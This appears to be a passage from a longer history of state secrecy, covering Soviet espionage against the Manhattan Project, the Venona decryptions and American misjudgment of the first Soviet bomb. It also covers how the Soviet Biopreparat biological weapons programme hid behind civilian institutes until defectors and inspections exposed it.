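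Much less is known about Japan. According to a Japanese documentary that Wellerstein discussed with a reader of his blog, Japanese intelligence had concluded by 1945 that the United States was not enriching uranium, and had noticed odd behaviour by the 509th, the air unit that later dropped the bombs. Wellerstein wished he could see the original sources. Japan once interrupted the project by accident. On 10 March 1945, a bomb-carrying balloon that it had released towards North America hit a power line, and the electrical surge briefly shut down all three Hanford reactors.

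### What Georgy Flerov noticed

Physicists began hiding their results before the Manhattan Project existed. In 1939 refugee scientists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. The Americans refused at first, but in April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, began persuading most of them to withhold their papers.

Anyone who followed the journals could see that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed this, and also that nobody was citing his paper on the spontaneous fission of uranium-238, in which atoms split without being hit by a neutron. He concluded from the journals alone that the Americans must be working on a nuclear programme in secret.

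German scientists noticed the same gap. At Farm Hall, Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, remarked that British and American journals had carried nothing on it since January 1940. In 1964 he recalled that he and his colleagues had taken the silence as a sign of secret work abroad, though none of them believed that anyone could finish a bomb during the war. If his memory was right, they inferred, like Flerov, that the work existed, but badly misjudged its progress. They could not have corrected this error from the journals, because the absence of papers did not show where the plants were, how large they had become or when a bomb would be ready.

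## How Soviet spies learned of the bomb and when they were caught

Georgy Flerov could infer only that an American bomb project existed. Soviet intelligence learned far more because people inside the British and American projects chose to help it. Most of them were communists who thought the Soviet Union should not be left behind, and several contacted the Soviets first.

### The first reports

In 1941, Britain secretly decided to start research on an atomic bomb. Within days, an informant in the British civil service told Moscow about the decision, according to Smithsonian Magazine. One early source was John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee supervised the British work. Cairncross had spied for Moscow since the mid-1930s and passed on the reports that reached Hankey's office. He did not confess until 1964.

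The first hint from the United States came through gossip. In late 1941 a physicist at Columbia University told a doctor friend that the chemist Harold Urey was about to leave for London to discuss an explosive of enormous power. The doctor, a communist, told Soviet intelligence officers in New York, who did not know what to make of the story but sent it to Moscow. The historian John Earl Haynes recounts this in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017). A few months later Moscow made the uranium bomb a leading priority for its New York officers and sent them a list of scientists to approach, but the officers failed to recruit any of them.

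Those officers belonged to the civilian service later called the KGB. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, ran its own spies and told the KGB little about them. In March 1942 Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia, swore a communist friend to secrecy and told him that Hiskey was working on a powerful radioactive bomb. The friend was a KGB courier, and the KGB spent years trying to recruit Hiskey without learning that he already worked for the GRU.

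*The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) traces what Hiskey's GRU contact, Arthur Adams, sent to Moscow. In June 1944 Moscow received about 1,000 pages on film from him, along with samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the GRU passed another 3,869 pages to an official overseeing the Soviet bomb project. It is unclear how much of this came from Hiskey.

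The KGB had little success inside the American project before 1944. It learned most of what it knew from sources in Britain, which exchanged information and later staff with the Americans. Another British source, the physicist Alan Nunn May, worked in Canada and gave Soviet officers data on the Chalk River reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235. A British court convicted him in 1946, after a Soviet code clerk in Ottawa defected.

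### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Klaus Fuchs did the most damage. He was a German physicist and Communist Party activist who took refuge in Britain after the Nazis came to power. When he joined the British bomb project, he offered information to Soviet intelligence through a party contact. In late 1943 Britain sent him to the United States with a delegation of scientists, and the GRU transferred him to the KGB. The GRU had told Fuchs to carry a book and a tennis ball to his first meeting in New York, and his courier to wear gloves and hold a third glove. KGB officers complained that they could not think of a dumber arrangement, but it worked.

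Fuchs's courier was Harry Gold, an American chemist who already collected industrial secrets for the KGB. Fuchs was then working on gaseous diffusion and developed the theory of the control system for the K-25 plant. When he moved to Los Alamos later in 1944, the KGB lost track of him for months, and he knew nobody there to report to. The KGB regained contact when he visited his sister, and Gold then travelled to New Mexico to meet him.

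Fuchs worked at Los Alamos on implosion for the plutonium bomb. The explosives had to go off together and squeeze the core evenly, which was one of the laboratory's hardest problems. He gave Gold detailed notes and sketches of the design. He returned to Britain in 1946, became head of theoretical physics at the Harwell atomic laboratory, and kept passing secrets until early 1949.

Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and learned the project's purpose only when he reached Los Alamos. In October 1944, aged 19 and on leave in New York, he went looking for a Soviet intelligence officer and had some trouble finding one. His former college roommate made the first courier trip to New Mexico. By May 1945 Hall had reported on methods of separating uranium isotopes, and he also supplied the implosion design. *Spies*, an older web page from Los Alamos, rated him as probably a fairly low-level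 source. That rating now looks too low, because he gave Moscow a second account of the bomb, independent of Fuchs's.

According to KGB records, Hall said that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon, and that it needed to follow the work so nobody could blackmail it at the peace conference. Fifty years later he still defended himself by citing the balance of power. He wrote that if he had helped prevent an American nuclear attack on China around 1950, he accepted the charge of having changed history.

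### The spies the Army assigned

Three more spies joined the project through the Army. It drafted David Greenglass, Oscar Seborer and George Koval and, because of their technical skills, assigned them to the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of soldiers who worked as the project's technicians.

Greenglass was a machinist who made models of parts for the implosion bomb. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a large industrial spy ring for the KGB. Rosenberg could not safely visit New Mexico because the Army already knew he was a communist, so he and his wife Ethel recruited Greenglass's wife Ruth, who persuaded her husband to spy. Greenglass supplied sketches and a piece of the trigger mechanism. The KGB then had a senior theorist, a junior physicist and a machinist describing the same weapon, and could check their reports against each other.

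Seborer, who had studied electrical engineering, came to Los Alamos from Oak Ridge in December 1944. He worked in the group that developed the circuit for firing the detonators simultaneously. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him as the fourth Soviet spy at the laboratory, but nobody has established what he passed on. His handler, a lawyer named Isidore Needleman, wrote that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But according to a 1947 KGB message, the spy group he belonged to "had hardly been used". Klehr and Haynes suspect that the group had earlier worked for the GRU, in which case both accounts could be true.

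Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, argues from the laboratory's files that Seborer, as a technician, would have understood a few electronic components but had little chance to learn about plutonium metallurgy or the shaping of the explosives. Carr rates his information as about equal in value to Greenglass's, and disputes the New York Times's 2020 suggestion that Seborer probably knew more than the other three.

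Koval was a trained GRU agent. He was born in Iowa, moved with his family to the Soviet Union in 1932 and returned to the United States in 1940 under his own name. At Oak Ridge, and from June 1945 at a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, he monitored radiation safety, a job that let him move freely around secret buildings. The Dayton laboratory prepared polonium for the bomb's initiator, the part that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. On 13 February 1946, the GRU received his account of how to make polonium, according to a biography by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

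### How Moscow used the material

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues that he was reading stolen papers. Instead, he suggested promising ideas in meetings and seminars and left the others to investigate them independently (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995, drawing on David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*).

During the war, Soviet leaders made little use of their spies' reports on the bomb. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the security services, distrusted the reports, and the leadership felt no urgency even when the United States was about to test its first bomb. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a top priority and put Beria in charge. Soviet intelligence soon sent Beria a detailed plan of the plutonium implosion bomb for his scientists to duplicate, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The scientists checked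 the stolen data laboriously, partly because they had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. The bomb they tested in 1949 was a copy of the American one.

### Why security failed

*Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Groves's security officers tapped telephones and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos. Investigators did better elsewhere. In 1943 an FBI microphone in the house of a communist organiser picked up Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist, offering to help the Soviet Union, and he lost his place on the project. In 1944, after a tip that Hiskey was a communist, Army investigators saw him with Adams. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army called him up and sent him to a base in northern Canada.

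The project employed Hiskey even though his former professors had described him to Army investigators as "an out-and-out Red", because he was a talented chemist, the project needed chemists, and many of the best scientists had left-wing sympathies. The Americans scrutinized Fuchs even less, accepting Britain's assurance that it had cleared its own people. Koval covered his years in the Soviet Union with invented jobs, and nobody checked them closely.

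Rivalry between agencies made things worse. The Army told the FBI so little that the Bureau took about two years to work out that the project existed. Surveillance teams from the two agencies once collided in a restaurant doorway in San Francisco while both were following a project chemist to lunch with a KGB officer. Neither agency was looking mainly for Soviet spies. Haynes ranks the Soviet Union fourth among their targets, behind Germany, Japan and Italy.

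Compartmentation was also looser at Los Alamos than at the factories. Technicians such as Seborer could see only what their tasks required, but the scientific staff had broader access. Fuchs went to technical meetings between divisions and knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. Stricter rules would have limited what he could steal, but they would also have kept other physicists from helping one another with implosion, and Groves badly wanted a bomb before the war ended.

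### How Venona exposed the network

Soviet officers in the United States reported to Moscow by commercial telegram, and the American government kept copies. The messages should have been unreadable. Clerks turned the words into digits and then added random digits from a pad, each page of which they were supposed to use only once. But the Soviets had reused some pages. If two messages, *p* and *q*, have the same random digits *k* added to them, an analyst can subtract one encrypted message from the other:

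(*p* + *k*) − (*q* + *k*) = *p* − *q*

The random digits cancel out, and the analyst can begin to guess at words that fit both messages.

US Army codebreakers started work on encrypted Soviet messages in 1943, in a project later called Venona, and began to read parts of them in 1946. In 1948 the codebreaker Meredith Gardner asked the FBI for copies of Soviet commercial messages from 1944, which helped him make major progress, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. The FBI assigned agent Robert Lamphere to work with him. Only messages sent up to 1945 could be decrypted, according to OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, a history from the US Department of Energy, but many of the people in them had never been suspected.

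The messages referred to spies by code names, and investigators had to match these to real people. This was easy for Fuchs because few senior scientists had worked first at Columbia and then at Los Alamos. By then he was back in Britain, where he at first denied everything but confessed after several interviews. He did not know his courier's real name. Lamphere recalled that Fuchs's description of the man would have fitted about two million American men, and that New York alone had at least 50,000 chemists. But the FBI already suspected Gold of industrial espionage, and on 22 May 1950 Fuchs identified him as the courier from a photograph.

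Gold confessed after agents found a map of Santa Fe in his home. He also told them about a soldier he had met at a flat in Albuquerque, and the address led them to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg. Haynes blames the KGB for the exposure of Greenglass and Rosenberg. Its officers were short of couriers, so they had sent Gold to meet two spies who worked at the same site, and once he talked they lost both networks.

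| Spy | When he passed on atomic secrets | When Western authorities identified him | When the public learned his name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Early 1940s to 1949 | 1949 | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | From late 1944 | By 1951 | 1995 |
| David Greenglass | 1945 | 1950 | 1950 |
| George Koval | 1944 to 1946 | 1954 or later | 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | During the war, exact dates unknown | 1955 | 2019 |

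Fuchs and Greenglass each spent nearly a decade in prison, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953. Hall was never prosecuted. He admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him, and the government was unwilling to reveal Venona in court. Moscow had known about Venona since 1949, when Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, reported it. The American public did not learn of it until 1995.

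Hiskey and Adams escaped trial for other reasons. In 1944 the Army feared that a court case would draw attention to the bomb project, and officials did not want a quarrel with a wartime ally. After the war those reasons mattered less, but much of the evidence came from illegal break-ins. Adams fled to the Soviet Union, and Hiskey refused to answer questions.

Koval sailed for Europe in 1948, years before the FBI began looking for him. His spying stayed so secret that Vladimir Putin, who publicly honoured him in 2007, may not have heard of him until 2006, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*.

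Seborer left the United States in July 1951 and vanished the following year. Security reviews had marked him as a risk for associating with communists but found no sign of espionage, and Venona's codebreakers never decrypted the message about his group. The FBI learned of him in 1954 and 1955 from Jack Childs, an informant in the American Communist Party whom Needleman trusted. Agents then had to investigate quietly because open questioning might have exposed Childs.

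Other spies may still be unknown. Some code names in the Venona messages have never been matched to a person, and far less has leaked from the GRU's archives than from the KGB's.

### How much time the spies saved

Historians agree that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without spies. Burr (2009) estimates that espionage saved it a year or two. Holloway puts the likely date without espionage at 1951 or 1952, which implies a saving of two to three years over the actual first test in 1949. Haynes stresses that espionage saved money as well as time. American engineers had tried several ways of enriching uranium and making plutonium, and Soviet engineers could skip those that had failed.

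In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether spying helped the Soviets finish any sooner, because their scientists spent a great deal of effort verifying what the spies sent. He accepts that the material saved them much uncertainty. The Soviets could also learn a lot without spies. The explosions had shown that a bomb was possible, and in August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a technical history that described the main production methods.

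A further objection is that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. A bomb needs both a design and material for its core, so an early copy of the design would have saved little time if the uranium took longer to obtain. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviets had no significant infrastructure for extracting uranium ore and had found no promising deposits, according to Physics Today. Much of the ore they later used contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the United States controlled nearly all the ore containing 50 per cent or more.

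This objection weakens the case for a large time saving but does not eliminate it, because the stolen information also affected how much uranium the Soviets needed. A gun-type bomb would have been simpler to design, but enriching enough uranium for one would have been slower and more expensive. With a reliable implosion design, they could use plutonium instead. Burr's estimate of a year or two therefore seems reasonable, though it rests on judgement rather than calculation. Even a short saving may have mattered, since Burr and Haynes both think that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

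### How the United States misjudged the Soviet bomb

American intelligence analysts also regarded uranium as the main obstacle, and they badly underestimated how much the Soviets could get. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts. In October 1946 the CIA's forerunner expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, and again on 20 September, three weeks after it.

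The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys and discounted better evidence from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in Soviet-occupied Germany. In January 1947 a source there reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure is useful for extracting uranium metal, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. That summer the source supplied shipping papers for three railway wagons bound for a uranium plant near Moscow.

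The CIA calculated that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. A June 1947 report recognised that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. At roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, these would make enough for a first bomb in 16 days at full power. But the report concluded that known Soviet ore reserves could not support such a project. In fact, the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

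Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists and engineers, trusted geological data more than a secret informant. They also based their timetable on the American project, and as late as July 1950 they believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on it. Their office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

### How filters on an aircraft revealed the test

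The Air Force had been preparing since 1947 to detect a foreign nuclear explosion, and by spring 1949 it was flying regular patrols over the North Pacific. On 3 September, five days after the Soviets exploded their bomb in Kazakhstan, a WB-29 weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying paper filters, and technicians found radioactive particles on them. The detection system had already raised 111 alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes.

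Further flights collected more samples, and Britain sent up its own aircraft as the contaminated air approached Scotland. The Navy found debris in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. Chemists at Los Alamos and a private laboratory, Tracerlab, identified the particles as fission products. Short-lived products disappear faster than long-lived ones, so the mixture showed that the debris was probably no more than a month old. Weather analysts traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. The Air Force's specialists concluded that the bomb had used plutonium.

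Truman announced the discovery of the Soviet test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months". The committee's chairman then read out the agency's estimate that the Soviets would have a bomb in mid-1953.

Stalin wanted to keep the test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own weapons programme. His government did not know that the Americans could detect a test from so far away. It later learned from spies at the British embassy how they had detected this one.

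## How the Soviet Union hid biological weapons work in civilian institutes

Zilinskas traces the Soviet biological weapons programme to a secret decree of 1928. For more than four decades, the armed forces ran it mainly in their own institutes. By the 1960s most of the work took place at three military sites. An institute in Kirov led the research, one at Zagorsk near Moscow studied viruses, and one at Sverdlovsk in the Urals produced germs in large quantities. The Sverdlovsk institute occupied a former infantry school, and its stated purpose was research on military hygiene.

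In the late 1960s the programme was doing badly. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unimportant, and Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked on the programme, recalled that the military command had considered ending it. Soviet biology was also weak. It was only beginning to recover from Stalin and Khrushchev's support for Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics.

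Civilian scientists helped to save the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist and Communist Party member, knew that Western laboratories were learning to move genes between organisms. In 1971 he and three colleagues told the party leadership that the new methods could produce better weapons. Apparently they mainly wanted money for their own field and had little hope of getting it for the field's scientific value alone. The leadership agreed, and on 24 April 1974 the state body in charge of the microbiological industry created Biopreparat.

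Biopreparat looked like an ordinary branch of Soviet industry, but its first director, Vsevolod Ogarkov, was a major general officially in the reserves. The Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate, which ran the military institutes, and the commission that oversaw all Soviet arms production supervised the secret work. Within two months Biopreparat took over chemical works at Berdsk and Omutninsk, which the government had planned in the late 1950s to make civilian products in peacetime and germs in wartime. Other ministries also ran parts of the programme. The Agriculture Ministry's institutes, for example, worked on diseases of crops and livestock.

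### Layers of cover

Biopreparat's outermost cover was a real pharmaceutical business. By 1988 Biopreparat had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled Soviet vaccine and antibiotic production, and its managers dealt with Western drug companies. Western specialists later estimated that civilian biotechnology made up no more than about 15 per cent of the work at any site, but this was enough to explain the fermenters and laboratory animals to local people.

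Institute staff heard different official stories, known as legends, depending on their clearance. The open legend was that the institute did civilian research. People with higher clearance heard that it was secretly developing defences against enemy germ weapons. Only a small group officially knew that the work was for attack. At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees belonged to that group.

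The claim that the work was defensive was especially useful because it explained almost everything a scientist was likely to see. A laboratory developing a vaccine needs dangerous germs, sealed rooms and infected animals, and a military laboratory has an obvious reason for secrecy. The claim was also partly true, since many of the institutes did both defensive and offensive work.

The staff probably knew more than the clearance figures suggest. Domaradskij said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for. Many employees could presumably guess, as the naval lieutenant had guessed the purpose of Oak Ridge, but they had no documents to prove it and nobody they could safely tell.

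The KGB had two departments in every institute and controlled each institute's records and communications. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and party leaders' papers referred to biological weapons as "special problems". KGB officers sometimes told staff in briefings that the Americans were doing the same work, but they never produced evidence. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. When the convention took effect in 1975, the party newspaper Pravda reported this but did not print the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction.

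### A treaty without inspectors

Britain's original proposal for the convention would have banned research on biological weapons and included some means of verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled that the Soviet military did not object to signing, because without international controls nobody would know whether the country complied. When it ratified the treaty, the Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons.

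Biopreparat's cover therefore had to satisfy neighbours, junior staff and satellite analysts, but not an inspector who could choose a building, take samples and ask why a plant had so much more capacity than its sales required. Even a good inspector might have accepted the claim that the work was defensive. But by November 1986 Soviet leaders expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreigners into Soviet plants, and they were discussing when to destroy their germ stockpiles and the machines that filled weapons. The military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions of the deadline, into 1990, and advanced research continued throughout.

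From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchanged yearly declarations about their biological research. The Soviet declarations described a purely defensive programme, and nobody had the right to check them. The strongest remedy was still a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia made such a complaint in 2022, over American biological activities in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for its resolution, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*.

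From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors.

### What Western services suspected before 1989

Western governments had known for decades that the Soviet Union worked on biological weapons. Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly in 1938 that his country was "fully prepared" to use them if an enemy did so first. In 1945 American forces captured two German intelligence officers who had collected information on the subject from Soviet prisoners of war. Some of it was wrong, but much of it was useful.

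Suspicion revived soon after the treaty took effect. In September 1975 the Boston Globe reported that American satellites had photographed what appeared to be germ weapon plants at Zagorsk, Sverdlovsk and Omutninsk. Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk were military sites, but Omutninsk already belonged to Biopreparat, founded a year earlier. American analysts had noticed the plant without recognising the organisation that ran it. In January 1984 the US government formally told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the convention.

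Western intelligence services knew, or strongly suspected, that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they badly underestimated its size and did not understand that most of it had moved into nominally civilian institutes. Satellites were little help because the buildings could pass for vaccine factories.

The West also had fewer people looking for biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and by mid-1971 the United States had destroyed its stocks. Specialists retired or moved to other work, and Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological weapons threat "nebulous". Nixon's decision had also left the impression that germs were too hard to control to be useful in war, although the American programme had produced weapons that the military accepted for use. Analysts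 who believed germs were impractical as weapons had little reason to expect that another country was spending heavily on them.

Soviet officials wrongly doubted that the United States would give up biological weapons, and they were dismissive when it invited them to see its converted laboratories. American intelligence had encouraged this doubt. From about 1965 it fed Soviet intelligence false reports about American germ research, and after November 1969 these included the claim that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive programme. The deception, which ended in mid-1971, could have helped persuade Moscow to expand its own work, but the available leadership papers do not mention it and no former insider has recalled hearing of it.

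### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The programme's most visible failure came in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in southern Sverdlovsk. At least 66 people died. KGB officers took away hospital records, and officials told residents that the disease came from contaminated meat.

News reached the West slowly because Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners. A Russian émigré magazine in West Germany reported an accident there that autumn, and newspapers picked up the story in early 1980, some estimating a thousand deaths. American analysts went back to satellite photographs from the previous spring and saw what looked like roadblocks and decontamination vehicles near Compound 19, the military site. In March 1980 the US government asked the Soviet government for an explanation. It replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, and it kept to this account through at least six American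 protests.

In 1988 Soviet health officials travelled to the United States to present their case in detail. They described 96 patients and blamed cattle feed made with contaminated bone meal. One of the visitors, Pyotr Burgasov, was a general who had been a deputy head of the Soviet biological defence programme.

Several American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The best known was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for the American renunciation. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and people can catch it from meat. The timing also seemed to fit. New patients had fallen ill over about six weeks, but specialists expected people who had inhaled anthrax spores to become ill within days, so a single cloud seemed unable to explain the later cases. US government analysts thought a release from Compound 19 more likely, but they could not examine the patients'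 records or visit the city.

Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had better evidence than either side because they had kept autopsy tissue samples and notes that the KGB had failed to collect. In 1993 they and two colleagues, one Russian and one American, published their findings on 42 of the dead. The damage in the victims' chests showed that they had breathed in the spores.

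In June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Meselson was able to take a team to the city, and its members returned the following year. They used an official list of the dead to find families, asked where each victim had lived and worked, and marked these places on a map. Most of the victims had spent their days in a narrow strip that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, about four kilometres away. Animals had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979, shortly before the first people fell ill.

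The team's map, published in 1994, settled the argument because it showed that the cases followed the wind, a pattern that infected meat would not have produced. The late cases were also consistent with a single release, because inhaled spores can remain in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease. Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, had already said in May 1992 that military work caused it.

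The United States suspected the right cause within a year, but outsiders took at least thirteen years to prove it. The suspicion revealed little about the wider programme because it concerned a military site that analysts were already watching. According to Zilinskas, the authorities closed the production plant soon after the accident and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Stepnogorsk belonged to Biopreparat, so the accident put more of the programme under civilian cover.

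### The "yellow rain" accusation

While the argument over Sverdlovsk continued, the United States made a second accusation, which was probably wrong. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union and its allies were using fungal poisons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell ill and died. An American laboratory had reported finding the poisons on a leaf and stem from Cambodia.

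Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the yellow spots were largely pollen. They proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes leave their nests in swarms and defecate together. In 1984 Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley experienced such a shower in Thailand. British government chemists tested samples for the poisons and found none. An American team in Thailand re-interviewed witnesses and could not confirm the original accounts of attacks.

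The US government never withdrew the charge, and some analysts still defend it. They point out that refugees in different places told similar stories, and that bee droppings on leaves do not rule out an attack. But histories of the Soviet programme written since the defections describe no production of fungal poisons, even though former insiders described many other secret projects. The bee explanation also accounts for the physical samples, which were the strongest part of the American case.

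The US government was right about Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about yellow rain, and the opposite was true of Meselson, so being right in one dispute was a poor guide to who would be right in the next. The weak evidence for yellow rain also made it easier to dismiss the stronger evidence from Sverdlovsk. Outsiders also had reason to distrust such accusations because the Soviet Union had invented many of its own. Soviet documents from 1953 state that its claims of American germ warfare in Korea were fraudulent.

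### Vladimir Pasechnik and the private protests

Vladimir Pasechnik directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad. In October 1989 he went to France on business with an equipment supplier and defected to Britain. As the head of an apparently civilian laboratory, he had an ordinary reason to visit Western companies. A scientist at a military institute would have had much more trouble getting permission for such a trip.

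British intelligence officers questioned him for several months. He could explain how the separate institutes fitted together, who really controlled them and what the work was for. Britain thus became confident of Biopreparat's purpose about fifteen and a half years after its founding, and shared what it learned with the United States.

The two governments kept the news secret. In May 1990 their ambassadors delivered a protest in Moscow and said they wanted to settle the matter quietly. Mikhail Gorbachev was negotiating large cuts in other weapons, and Western leaders did not want to weaken him at home. The public and most treaty members therefore remained unaware of Biopreparat's purpose.

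Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a three-page memorandum that month. It described the programme, but included some false information and said that the Americans had one too. Gorbachev first told Western leaders that he did not know about the matter and would find out. Later he told them that no such programme existed. By one account, only Gorbachev, Zaikov, the defence minister and the head of the KGB knew everything. Since the KGB and the military controlled what Gorbachev heard, it is hard to say how much of what he told the West was a deliberate lie.

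The foreign ministry had to defend a story that its own officials did not believe. Biopreparat and the arms-production commission wrote the formal reply to the protest. Biopreparat's first deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, took it to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov. Karpov told Alibekov that he knew what work Alibekov did and that nothing in the document was true.

### The visits of 1991

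In January 1991 the Soviet government let a British and American team make secret visits to four Biopreparat institutes. The visitors knew from Pasechnik what to look for, but their hosts had had months to prepare. Staff had removed equipment from laboratories, and large production tanks were clean and sterile. Officials answered many questions with denials or long speeches.

The preparations did not hide everything. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts took the visitors into a dark test chamber and said the light did not work. One visitor used a torch and saw dents in the steel, which suggested explosions inside. The hosts said workmen had made the marks with hammers when they fitted the door. At Vector, a staff member told David Kelly, a British microbiologist, that the laboratory worked with smallpox virus, but senior officials quickly denied it. Under an international agreement, only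 one laboratory in Moscow and one in the United States were supposed to hold the virus.

The hosts had an innocent explanation for each observation, so none of this was proof. But the team had also seen that the buildings were as large as Pasechnik had described, which was difficult to explain by the civilian work. Without him, the team would probably not have known which institutes to ask to visit.

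The Soviet Union had asked for visits in return, and a Soviet team that included Alibekov toured American sites in December 1991. He had believed the Americans were hiding their own programme, but he found old facilities that had clearly been out of use for years. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards, moved to the United States in 1992 and changed his name to Ken Alibek.

Pasechnik had run one institute, while Alibek had been second in command of all of them and had earlier headed the plant at Stepnogorsk. In Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker cites Alibek's total of about 70,000 people across all the ministries involved. That is higher than the Federation of American Scientists' figures but close to another Western estimate of at least 65,000. Some of Alibek's other claims need more caution. He later said in public that the Soviet military had planned to put germs on SS-18 intercontinental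 missiles. He had not mentioned this in his official debriefings, and American intelligence agencies do not believe such a weapon existed, although some Western specialists have accepted similar claims.

### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Process

Soon after becoming leader of an independent Russia at the end of 1991, Yeltsin privately told Western leaders that the Soviet government had lied to them. On 11 April 1992 he publicly ordered an end to the offensive programme, but he relied on men who had run it or similar programmes to carry out the order. He put Anatoly Kuntsevich, a chemical weapons general, in charge of the commission that was to dismantle the programme. He promised to dismiss Kuntsevich and several other generals, but never did so over this issue.

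In 1992 Russia submitted an incomplete declaration of its past biological work. Another defector from Pasechnik's old institute brought further evidence, and British and American officials demanded a meeting in Moscow that September. The three governments signed a joint statement in which Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and that some of the work had continued until March 1992. Russia also promised to allow visits to any non-military site, and later to military ones, and it would have the same rights in the West. Diplomats called this arrangement the Trilateral Process.

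Visits to non-military sites took place until 1994 and confirmed what the British and Americans had suspected. The arrangement broke down when the British and Americans asked to see the military institutes. Russian negotiators insisted that all three sides first agree on detailed rules and definitions. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. Such demands were difficult to refuse outright because each side was supposed to receive equal access, even though only Russia had admitted to a recent offensive programme.

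Yeltsin complained that his own deputies were stonewalling him, and the Defence Ministry reversed concessions that Russian diplomats had made. By 1996 he had told President Bill Clinton that he did not want to discuss the subject further, and the process was over. Foreign inspectors had never entered the three main military institutes. In December 1998 American and Russian officers met at a military academy in Tambov and agreed in principle to exchange visits to their biological defence sites, but the three institutes stayed closed.

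### What remains closed

The U.S. State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025) concludes that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the report, Russia took over the Soviet programme and kept developing it. Russia's annual declarations have never mentioned the Defence Ministry's sites, and Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. The United States and Russia did not discuss the matter in 2024.

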